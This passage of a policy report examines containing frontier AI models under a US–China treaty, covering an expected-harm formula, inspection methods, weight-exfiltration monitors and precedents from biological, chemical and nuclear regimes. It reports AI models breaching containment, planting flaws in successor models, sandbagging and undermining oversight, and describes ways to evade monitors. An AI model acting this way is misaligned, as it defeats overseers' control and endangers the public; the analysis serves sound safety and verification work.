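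Some of the remedies concern the tasks and the models rather than containment. Anthropic and AISI now check that a task has a permitted solution, since an impossible one pushes a model towards forbidden methods. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (reward-based training) until it had tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI therefore responded to a containment failure partly by setting itself an alignment condition. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers.

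### How much better walls can help

A simple formula helps to separate the harm that walls can prevent from the harm that they cannot:

Expected harm = m × [b × L_out + (1 − b) × L_in]

Here m is the chance that the model is seriously misaligned, and b is the chance that such a model breaches containment. L_out is the expected loss if it gets out, and L_in is the expected loss if it stays inside and does damage through authorised work. Without containment, b is 1 and the expected harm is m × L_out.

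Suppose that L_in is a fifth of L_out. If b is 0.1, the part in brackets is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so 28 per cent of the uncontained harm remains. If a breach is ten times less likely, so that b is 0.01, the result is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208, and about 21 per cent remains. Even with perfect containment, where b is 0, 20 per cent remains. The first few security measures therefore reduce the harm a great deal, but a laboratory that has already reduced b to 0.01 can reduce it by less than one further percentage point through better containment.

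How soon this happens depends on the ratio of L_in to L_out, which nobody has measured. The figures below for the share of uncontained harm that remains are illustrative.

| L_in as a share of L_out | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 | Perfect walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fiftieth | 11.8% | 3.0% | 2% |
| One fifth | 28% | 20.8% | 20% |
| One half | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

If the ratio r is one fiftieth, better containment is well worth having, since reducing b from 0.1 to 0.01 removes about three quarters of the remaining harm. If r is one half, the same improvement removes less than a tenth. Harm from within becomes the larger part once b falls below r ÷ (1 + r). If r is one fifth, that threshold is about 17 per cent, and a facility with b at that level is not especially secure.

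The ratio depends mostly on what the laboratory uses the model for. It is probably low for a model that only answers ten chemists' questions about catalysts. It could be close to 1 for a model that designs its successor, because a flaw that it plants may reach everyone who later uses the new model, even though the laboratory spent heavily to contain the first one.

L_in also depends on whether staff notice sabotage in time to undo it. Anthropic argues in its August report that current models probably cannot undermine oversight without leaving traces, and that a model would usually need many attempts to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, for example, 20 attempts would all go unnoticed only about 12 per cent of the time, but a single well-placed flaw would go unnoticed 90 per cent of the time. Deliberately poor work is even harder to catch,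 because it looks like an ordinary failure. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice even the obvious cases, because it found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

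The formula leaves out some of the value of security. A thief can misuse a perfectly aligned model, so protecting the weights is worthwhile even if m is zero. The formula also treats b as fixed, although a more capable model is more likely to escape, and the chance of at least one breach rises with the number of facilities and years. An agreement would therefore need strong weight security and containment.

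Premise 4 is therefore sound for theft, escape and attacks on outside networks, if the facility is secure enough for the model in it. It is weak for sabotage, influence and approved work, and once security passes a fairly modest level, those three sources account for most of the expected harm. Reducing m would lower every part of the total proportionally, but requires progress on alignment. Without that progress, reducing L_in means giving the model less important work, and the work that most needs restricting is the AI research a frontier laboratory would want permission to do.

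## What inspectors could confirm

Suppose the United States and China have each agreed to keep their most capable model in one declared facility under containment conditions, and each sends a team to inspect the other's site. Each team has a description of the building, network, chips, staff and permitted work, and has to decide whether to believe it. Premise 3 of the argument for substitution is that such teams could check the description well enough.

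Inspectors could confirm some properties much better than others. The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that the host state, the country where the facility is, lets the inspectors in.

| Property | Main way to check it | Ready now? | Confidence | How a host state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and cabling | Comparison with the declared design, then cameras and seals | Yes | High for whatever inspectors can see | Hide a transmitter, or lay a cable between visits |
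| Outgoing data capacity | Tests of the device that enforces the cap | Yes for the cap; a full record of traffic needs new hardware | High for known cables | Carry disks out, or use a channel nobody has thought of |
| Number and identity of chips | Counts and random samples | Yes for counting | High for number, moderate for identity | Install dummies or altered chips |
| Signed code only | Reports signed by the chips | Needs more secure chips | Low | Extract a chip's key, or sign a forbidden program |
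| Staff access | Gate records, cameras and interviews | Yes | High for who enters, low for what they do | Put an intelligence officer on the list |
| Use within scope | Records of use and recomputed samples of output | Partly; needs computers that both sides trust | Low | Hide a forbidden task inside a permitted one |
| No undeclared copy of the weights | Chip tracking, satellites, spies and whistleblowers | Partly | Very low | Copy the weights before inspections begin |

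Inspectors can confirm the presence of physical objects much more easily than they can check software, because a computer running a forbidden program looks the same as one running a permitted program. Confirming that something is absent is even harder. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has something by showing it, but no single demonstration proves that it has nothing hidden. Inspectors can partly get around this by using totals. If records of production and sales put a country's stock at 100,000 chips and inspectors have accounted for 97,000, a secret facility can have at most 3,000. Totals do not help with weights, since anyone can copy a file and keep the original.

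### Buildings, cables and staff

Inspectors can check a building most easily while it is being built. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, compares each facility with its declared design, partly through visits during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the same for data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Checking an existing building takes more work because inspectors would have to open walls and floors.

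Inspectors then need to know that the building stays as they found it. Seals show whether anyone has opened a cabinet, though they can't prevent it. Cameras can watch the doors and racks, and Harack and colleagues would add infrared, sound, radar and vibration sensors. When installed properly, these sensors reveal tampering but not what the chips are calculating, so the host discloses little by accepting them. Inspectors would spend a lot of time at the site at first. Later they would return at random times, whenever the host wanted to replace equipment, and for challenge inspections, which a party can demand if it suspects a breach.

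*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues' view that the most demanding grade of audit is not yet feasible. That grade combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. A treaty could therefore begin with ordinary inspections, but rivals would want audits close to the most demanding grade.

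Inspectors would find it harder to confirm an air gap than a wall. They can trace cables, but a host could hide a small radio transmitter or send signals as sound, and staff can carry data out. Even an honest operator can be wrong about isolation, as Anthropic was when it believed its hacking tests were sealed. Harack and colleagues think it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped facility. Part of the difficulty is presumably that continuous monitoring needs a line to send out its readings, which would break the air gap. Inspectors could collect camera recordings in person, but then they might not learn of a breach until weeks after it happened.

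Inspectors could check staff access mostly by comparing the people who pass through the gate with a declared list. Cameras could also show whether two people were present whenever the rules require two. Inspectors would not know what those people did at their desks or whom they worked for. If the host listed an intelligence officer as a network engineer, the officer's name and face would match the list. If the network extended to offices in other cities, as the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows, inspectors would have to watch all of those offices too.

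### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to track chips that could start as soon as a host admitted inspectors. The host declares its chips in a registry, and inspectors count them, examine a random sample, and use cameras to check that none leave. Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If the host has replaced 1 per cent of the chips with dummies, a random sample of 300 will include at least one dummy about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). If it has replaced only 0.1 per cent, a sample of that size will include a dummy about 26 per cent of the time.

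Inspectors would find it harder to confirm what each chip is. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret key for signing messages, but a host that extracted the key could make another device pass for the chip. Baker and colleagues find that protections of this kind have a mixed record at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

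Inspectors also can't easily check whether a chip's maker has added something to its design. According to Harack and colleagues, any technique that might reveal the full structure of an advanced chip would destroy it. American inspectors at a site full of Huawei chips would therefore have to take much of the design on trust, as would Chinese inspectors at a site full of Nvidia chips.

### Data that leaves the site

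Inspectors can test a data cap by trying to send more data through the device than the cap allows. They can then seal the device so that the result remains valid after they leave. But a cap limits only the amount of data, and inspectors may also want to know what the data contained.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that sits on every line between a data centre and the outside world and calculates a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but changes if the data changes. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. It can later pick some of them and require the host to submit the original data to a separate secure facility, where computers check whether the data matches the hashes and complies with the agreement. The host has to keep the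 data for as long as a challenge is possible.

Random challenges need to cover only a small part of the traffic. If the host has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, let the host see what goes to the inspecting state and confirm that it contains only hashes. The gateway also rewrites parts of each data packet and adjusts its timing, because a host could hide messages in either.

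Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers' work for a few months, but so far it is only a design. It assumes that someone is watching the building closely enough to know that every line passes through the gateway. The device is meant to catch the results of secret work as they leave the building, so it might not detect a new model that a laboratory secretly trained and kept inside.

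### What the computers are doing

Inspectors have to rely on the chip itself to check a rule that only signed code may run, because they cannot see a program running. The chip records which software it has loaded and signs that record with its secret key, a process called attestation.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from the company OPAQUE that keeps a model's weights encrypted until the computer that will run them proves that it meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE says that it has run the process on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, although its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence. Even on real hardware, an attacker who has extracted a key from the chip can produce signatures that are indistinguishable from authorised ones. A host state has the chips in its own building, so it has plenty of time to extract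 the key.

A signature proves only that someone with the right key approved the program. A host state could order a developer to sign a program that copies the weights. To rule this out, inspectors would have to read the code, which contains many of the methods the developer most wants to keep secret.

Baker and colleagues therefore also consider devices outside the chips. Network taps can record data passing between machines, and sensors can measure power use. If the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, or the work takes suspiciously long, the host may be running something else. These estimates are imprecise, and in a facility with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error could hide 5,000 chips' worth of undeclared work. Harack and colleagues add that inspectors cannot yet reliably tell from power data what kind of work chips are doing, even if the operator is not trying to hide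 it.

Inspectors could also recompute samples of a model's output, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes as a way to catch weights hidden in ordinary answers. In the paper's tests on one model, this method cut an attacker's capacity to hide data by more than 99.5 per cent. With that reduction, stealing a 1-terabyte model through its answers would take more than 200 days if it would otherwise take about one day. Recomputing also gives inspectors some evidence that the declared model produced the answers.

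Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, describe a monitor for catching a patient thief who alters each answer so little that no single answer looks suspicious. The monitor keeps a running score, which rises when an answer differs from the recomputed one by more than hardware noise usually explains, and falls otherwise. It sounds an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever gives a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, however long it runs, as long as the normal rate of mismatches does not change.

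In tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated thief who did not know the seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. It typically needed 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could alter only words where the model gave two choices almost equal probability, and such changes look like noise. On one model, this thief sent out about 0.03 bits per token, and the monitor never caught it within 250 answers.

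At that rate, a public service producing a million tokens a second would take about 17 years to leak 2 terabytes of weights, or two months if the thief had compressed them a hundredfold. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 30 answers. A host state that runs the servers would probably know the seed, so the less encouraging results are the relevant ones for a treaty. Inspectors would also need a trusted computer holding the same weights, and no host will want to provide one.

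Limits on tasks are the hardest part of deployment scope to check, because inspectors or their software would have to read the requests. Even then, the host could split a forbidden project into requests that each look harmless.

Staff at the site may provide better evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting whistleblowers, for example by guaranteeing them asylum, and letting inspectors interview staff in neutral places. Large projects have many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. But a host could involve only a few loyal people in a violation, and it will need fewer as AI takes over more of the research. A laboratory close to automating AI research may therefore have few staff who know enough to report anything.

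### What needs new hardware

Inspectors could start using counts, cameras, seals, interviews and whistleblower programmes almost immediately. Most of the methods for checking software need hardware that either doesn't exist or isn't secure enough. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would take at least two years to build secure location reporting into chips. A separate processor beside each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, would take one or two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install.

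Replacing insecure chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. Devices outside the chips are more promising, and Harack and colleagues think that several months of concentrated work might be enough to design, build and install some of them. Until then, as Scher and Thiergart note, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, but hosts will find that harder to accept.

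### Undeclared copies

A host could copy the weights onto a disk, send it to a military base and open the declared facility to inspectors the next morning. The inspectors might then find everything in order for years, because nothing in the file at the declared site would reveal that another copy exists. Harack and colleagues call it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data.

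Scher and Thiergart argue that to oversee every use of a model, inspectors would have to know about every running copy and be sure that the required oversight applies to each. They conclude that the most promising approach is to keep the weights at a small number of monitored sites, provided that the security also holds against insiders, including the developer itself. This condition is hard to meet because the developer creates the weights and has them before anyone else does. To ensure that the weights never exist outside a monitored site, inspectors would probably have to be there before training starts, which is no longer possible for existing models.

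Another proposal is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, which again depends on the security of the chips. A more speculative scheme would run one essential part of the model only in a monitored data centre, so that a copy elsewhere would be useless unless its owner could reconstruct the missing part.

Inspectors could look for the chips needed to run an undeclared copy of a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. A 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 30 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, so a single undeclared copy could run in one room.

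Chip records also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total, but it searched only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably locate more. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors.

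A host could also build a data centre somewhere unusual, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether other states could detect one there, and that it is unclear whether one could be large enough to train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience building such facilities, and that a state that hired one would create more potential whistleblowers.

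Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous work needs less computing power, searching for hidden chips will fail before monitoring declared sites does. For now, chip tracking limits how much a host could do with an undeclared copy. A host could not easily run 100,000 copies in secret to design the next model, but it could run a few to plan cyberattacks, and inspectors would probably never know.

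### A host that helps with the breach

Weight security standards assume that the operator wants to stop the weights from getting out. In the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a facility meets the building rules, and the company decides which employees to clear. That is sensible for a company worried about foreign spies, but inspectors also have to consider that the host government may want a secret copy for its armed forces and may order the company to help.

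Many of the safeguards stop working if the government itself orders the weights to be copied. The two-person rule doesn't prevent copying if both people are following the same order. Guards will let an approved courier leave with a disk, and the officials who keep the gate records can change them. Someone can replace the device that caps outgoing data during a staged power cut. A laboratory could meet every requirement in the SL5 draft in good faith, and its government could still have a copy of the weights within a week.

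Some safeguards against foreign recruiters also make the inspectors' work harder, because employees are less likely to become whistleblowers. Careful vetting selects people who are loyal to their employer and country, and confidentiality agreements stop them from talking after they leave. If each employee knows only a small part of the work, few will recognise a violation.

Scher and Thiergart's assumption suits a treaty better. Their adversary is a leading state with physical access to the chips, which may spend billions of dollars on defeating the inspections. They want verification to make violations at least a hundred times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times longer. RAND's levels do not measure this, because even the strongest attacker they cover starts outside the building or with a few recruits inside it, whereas a host state owns the building.

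A treaty could reduce the problem by making the important controls depend on both sides. Inspectors could bring their own seals and cameras. In one of Harack and colleagues' schemes, a gateway encrypts the data leaving the facility with keys from both states, so that neither can read it without the other. But this protects only data that passes through the gateway, so it would not stop someone from carrying data out on a disk.

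If the host is disloyal, inspections mostly provide a warning. A warning is quite useful for chips. If a camera shows that 2,000 chips are missing, the other side can demand an explanation and look for them, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that cutting the power can stop a monitored facility as a last resort. A warning is less useful for weights, because nobody can make a state give back every copy of a file. Premise 3 is therefore reasonable as a claim about the physical condition of a declared site, but not as a claim that the weights are nowhere else.

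### The cost of showing defences to a rival

SL5 is supposed to stop the best intelligence services in the world, and in a treaty between the United States and China, the inspectors would work for governments that run those services. An inspector who checks the cameras also learns which areas they miss, and a staff list is useful to anyone who wants to recruit a spy. Monitoring equipment can carry hidden functions, and some of it is risky even when it works as intended. Harack and colleagues note, for example, that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a chip that otherwise keeps its work encrypted.

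The problem is older than AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Harack and colleagues draw on, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe it as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to assure a rival that the host is complying, but not so much that they endanger the host.

On an inspection scale from 0 to 10, if the inspecting state needs at least 4 to detect cheating and the host can safely allow 6, they can agree on 5. If the inspecting state needs 7, no level suits both, and they may keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

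Harack and colleagues say the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, whether an inspection reveals more than it needs to, and how much the rival already knows. In one of their examples, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

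Inspections of an AI laboratory work best for counting chips and checking seals, and the host loses little by allowing these. To check signed code and permitted use, inspectors would need to read the laboratory's code and its staff's requests to the model, and the host would lose much more by allowing that. A search for undeclared copies of the model might have to include military bases.

### Managed access and neutral inspectors

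Managed access lets the host shield some secrets while showing that it complies. The host could cover screens, keep inspectors to an agreed route and have its own staff accompany them, as nuclear inspectors' hosts have done for decades. Interviewers could ask only agreed questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple monitoring devices, publish the designs and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have no reason to go near those sites.

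These measures let inspectors examine more without further weakening the host's security. But the host could use any shielded area to hide something, such as a second network in a room inspectors may not enter. An agreement could limit this risk by allowing only small shielded areas and letting inspectors check from outside that no cables run into them. Shielding helps less with software because inspectors usually need to examine the secret itself.

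Neutral inspectors, from a third country or an international body, would keep the rival's officials out of the building. Harack and colleagues expect hosts to prefer this arrangement, while the state that wants assurance is likely to prefer direct inspection because it gets more reliable information. A neutral body would also have to recruit people who understand frontier AI without recruiting either side's spies. Even then, the United States would have to accept a report about a Chinese facility that it could not check for itself, and China would have to do the same for American facilities. Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so governments would probably continue to rely on their own spies as well.

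### The jointly verified data centre

Harack and colleagues propose that computers do the most sensitive inspections in a neutral country, at a data centre both sides have checked. While the host's facility runs, it produces fingerprints of its data, code and results, as in the gateway design, and both sides keep them. The host later sends the originals to the neutral site in encrypted form. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints and run the other side's tests on them, without showing the tests to the host or the data to the other side. They release only the result, which may be just "pass" or "fail", and then delete the data.

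Both states would guard the site, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Either state might also reserve the right to erase or destroy the memory if it feared an attack. Baker and colleagues describe a smaller arrangement for the same purpose, which they call a trusted cluster. The inspecting state provides and operates the computers, while the host controls the space around them and checks what comes out.

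A facility like this would help most with the properties that ordinary inspections are worst at checking. It could recompute samples of a model's output, compare the code that ran with the code both sides had approved, and search staff requests for forbidden tasks, all without an inspector reading any of the material. But the rules would have to be precise enough for software to apply, and the facility could not fully reconstruct what happened if a model had used tools on the internet. It could also check only the data that the declared facility had fingerprinted, so it would miss an undeclared copy.

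Harack and colleagues write that construction of the neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately, but that there is no publicly known robust way to secure it. They consider its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. The host would send its most valuable secrets, perhaps including the weights, to a foreign building that its main rival helps to guard. A laboratory trying to reach SL5 would have to make a very large exception to allow this.

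They also suggest a more ambitious use of neutral sites, developing and running the models there. The checking computers could then stand next to the ones doing the work, and a state that left the agreement would lose access to some of its chips. If training took place under joint guard, neither state would ever have the weights alone, so neither would have an easy chance to copy them secretly. This would come closer to meeting Scher and Thiergart's condition that security must hold against the developer than any inspection of a national laboratory would. But, as with the single international laboratory in some treaty proposals, each government would have to give up sole control of its best model.

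## Existing agreements that permit dangerous work under containment

States already accept that some of them keep smallpox virus, poliovirus, nerve agents and plutonium. Their acceptance depends on where the material is, how much of it there is and how well its holder guards it, rather than on proof that it is safe. Under the proposal for AI, containment would likewise replace proof of safety as the condition for permission. The four existing regimes differ a good deal in who checks that their conditions are met.

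| Material | Main limit | Who inspects | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Two laboratories, approved research only | Experts sent by the World Health Organization (WHO) | Every two years |
| Poliovirus | Facilities that a government designates as essential | The host country's own authority | Full audit every three years after certification |
| Most dangerous chemical agents | One tonne per state, made mainly at one small facility | An international inspectorate | No fixed interval; depends on the risk |
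| Nuclear material (quantities) | Peaceful use only | The IAEA | Often enough to detect a diversion within a month to a year |
| Nuclear material (physical protection) | National rules | The state itself | IAEA review only when the state asks |

### Smallpox

Since smallpox was eradicated, two laboratories have had permission to hold the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, a committee convened in 1999 oversees all research with live virus and the distribution of its DNA to other scientists. The permission is quite specific. WHO's slides on the 2020 to 2023 programme list the planned work down to the number of virus samples to sequence. In 2024 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, endorsed keeping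 the virus and planned to review the question by 2029.

A 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years, but WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* shows some long gaps between visits. Inspectors did not visit VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, presumably in large part because of the pandemic. In September 2019, a gas explosion started a fire in one of VECTOR's buildings. The centre said that the affected room held no dangerous material, and WHO did not inspect the site for another four years.

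WHO's (2018) report on a 2017 visit to Atlanta illustrates what inspectors see. The inspectors had five days, including one for the laboratory, its machinery, the long-term store and an isolation hospital. CDC allowed two of them into the store. The team read logbooks, manuals and minutes, and chose a transfer of material to watch on video. They had timed the visit for the annual shutdown so that they could enter areas that are hard to reach while staff handle live virus, which meant they saw nobody at work. They asked for a document on fumigating the hospital's patient rooms but did not receive it.

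WHO grades problems from 1, where improvement is advisable, to 3, where the laboratory must act immediately. It found no grade 3 problems in 2017, and WHO (2026) again reports none needing immediate correction after a visit to Atlanta this spring. These results are reassuring about the building and its management, but a similar inspection of an idle data centre would reveal little about what staff ask a model to do.

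Two representatives of the Russian laboratory observed the 2017 inspection, leaving only for the team's closed discussions and the delivery of the results. This is an encouraging precedent, because the United States let a rival's specialists watch an inspection of one of its most sensitive laboratories. However, both laboratories had agreed to the inspection protocol, and neither had much to steal from the other because each already held the virus.

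### Polio

Poliovirus is harder to confine to a few places because vaccine manufacturers need it. Under WHO's containment plan, a government designates the facilities that need to keep the virus for a critical purpose, such as vaccine production or essential research. Each facility first obtains a certificate of participation and then works towards a full certificate of containment. In the meantime, it can hold an interim certificate if temporary measures cover the gaps in its containment.

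The host country's national authority carries out the audits and issues the certificates, which a global commission countersigns after reviewing the application. Auditors are entitled to see all relevant areas, documents and staff. But the 2017 rules (WHO 2017) do not provide for audits by WHO or the commission, and they leave the final decision on revoking a certificate to the national authority. Taking part is also voluntary, as the draft of the revised rules, WHO's *Poliovirus Containment Certification Scheme, 2nd edition* (2024), acknowledges.

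Poliovirus facilities have repeatedly missed their deadlines. They were due to apply for certificates of participation by the end of 2019. In August 2020, Moffett, Llewellyn and colleagues counted 73 designated facilities, of which 32 had enrolled and none had full certification (*Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation*, 2020). A Belgian facility obtained the first full certificate in March 2025, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Australia, Belgium, Hungary, Canada, France and Indonesia achieve poliovirus containment certification*.

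The current deadline for full certification is the end of 2026. GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) reports that, as of 3 August, ten of 70 facilities had full certificates and 12 had interim ones, some of which may have expired. Progress has sped up, since only three had full certificates the previous November, but most facilities will almost certainly miss the deadline. The draft rules allow for this by letting a facility that can justify the delay ask to reach only the interim stage by then.

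The United States has 22 of the 70 facilities and China has seven, and none of the 29 is fully certified. GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026) records the commission's deep concern about both countries. The commission lacked information on containment in the United States. None of the Chinese facilities had even a certificate of participation, and China's national authority had been unable to make progress despite its efforts. Ottendorfer, Haynes Smith and Jorgensen, who work at CDC, mention the White House's January 2025 announcement that the United States would withdraw from WHO. That decision may partly explain the lack of information, although the United States still admitted WHO's smallpox inspectors in 2026.

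The polio scheme has been more successful at reducing the number of sites, which fell from 102 in 2018 to 70. It also requires countries that host a facility to keep vaccination rates high and have adequate sanitation, so that an escaped virus would infect fewer people. The proposed conditions for AI include no equivalent. A comparable rule might require a government to have important software repaired before a laboratory could run a model capable of attacking that software. This would reduce the harm from an escape without requiring a more secure building, though a model that reached the internet could attack computers in countries that hadn't made the repairs.

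### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets states keep small amounts of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, for research, medicine and protection against attack. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals, which the treaty lists in Schedule 1, and acquire no more than one tonne a year. With some exceptions, it must make them at a single small-scale facility.

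The treaty also limits the facility's equipment. No reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, the combined volume of vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines must not be designed to run continuously. An inspector can check a vessel's size without knowing what the staff intend to make in it, and small vessels slow down any state that decides to cheat.

A state must send the OPCW the location, technical description and equipment list of a new facility at least 180 days before it opens, and give the same notice of any changes. Every year it declares what the facility made and what it plans to make. The OPCW verifies this information with inspections and monitoring instruments, following detailed procedures agreed for each site.

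The exceptions are fairly generous. A second facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others may make up to 10 kilograms each for research or medicine. FAS's copy of the rules, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, requires inspectors at these other facilities to also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare the work or admit inspectors. But if 10 milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill an adult, 100 grams is about 10,000 lethal doses. The limits are designed to prevent a military arsenal and would do less to prevent a single attack.

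States mostly seem to comply at declared sites. OPCW (2024) counted 24 states that had declared Schedule 1 facilities, and OPCW (2026) notes that three states filed their 2026 plans late. The serious failures have involved undeclared chemicals or sites. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but inspectors never confirmed that the declaration was complete. Inspectors gained better access after the government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2025) expected the remaining task to be more complex than the original destruction, partly because of the unprecedented number of sites. According to a speaker in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), at least two sites that OPCW visited in 2025 may be ones Syria should have declared.

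Russia is a more disputed case. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. If Britain was right, Russia still had a chemical weapon after inspectors had correctly verified the destruction of everything it had declared.

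### Nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets the aim of promptly detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The IAEA puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if a state could use the material in a weapon almost at once, and within a year if the material needs much more processing.

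Inspectors look for missing material by comparing records with measurements:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 88, they have 2 kilograms to explain. Measurement errors matter more at a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent measurement error could hide 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras and seals.

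Routine inspections cover only agreed points at declared facilities. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a nuclear site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice in the states that accept it. Inspectors had more success in North Korea in 1992, because nuclear work leaves physical traces that they can detect long afterwards. Their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

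The United States and China have not accepted compulsory inspection of all their civilian nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, so they choose which facilities to offer, and the IAEA selects a few of those to inspect. The strictest rules in the nuclear regime therefore do not apply to the two states that matter most for an AI agreement.

International supervision is looser for physical protection (the guards, fences and alarms that keep thieves out) than for quantities of nuclear material. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2005, requires states to protect material and facilities, but makes each state entirely responsible for its own arrangements. A government can invite an IAEA team to review those arrangements, as the United States did in 2013 and China in 2017, and can decide whether to publish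 the results.

Protection by national governments can fail even at important sites. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outside wall of a building that stored highly enriched uranium. They did not want to steal the uranium, but a better-equipped group might have done more damage.

Inspecting weight security would be more like inspecting the physical protection of nuclear material than counting plutonium, because inspectors would have to examine the defences themselves. An AI agreement that made such inspections compulsory would therefore require the United States and China to open up the kind of defences that states have kept under their own control in the nuclear regime.

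### When containment failed

Some of the most informative failures happened at laboratories that were following rules or believed they were. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out near Pirbright in southern England, where a public research institute and the vaccine company Merial both had licences to work with the virus. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains, and that construction vehicles then carried contaminated soil past a farm. The institute and the company shared the drains. Both had known for some time that the drains needed work, but they had not agreed who should pay. The government department that licensed the site was also a major customer of the institute.

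A data centre could have the same problem if an otherwise well-protected enclave for model weights shared power or cooling with the rest of the building. Pirbright is also a reason to keep the inspector separate from anyone who pays for or benefits from the work. That separation would be difficult under an AI agreement that relied on national authorities, because a government may be the main customer of the laboratory it inspects.

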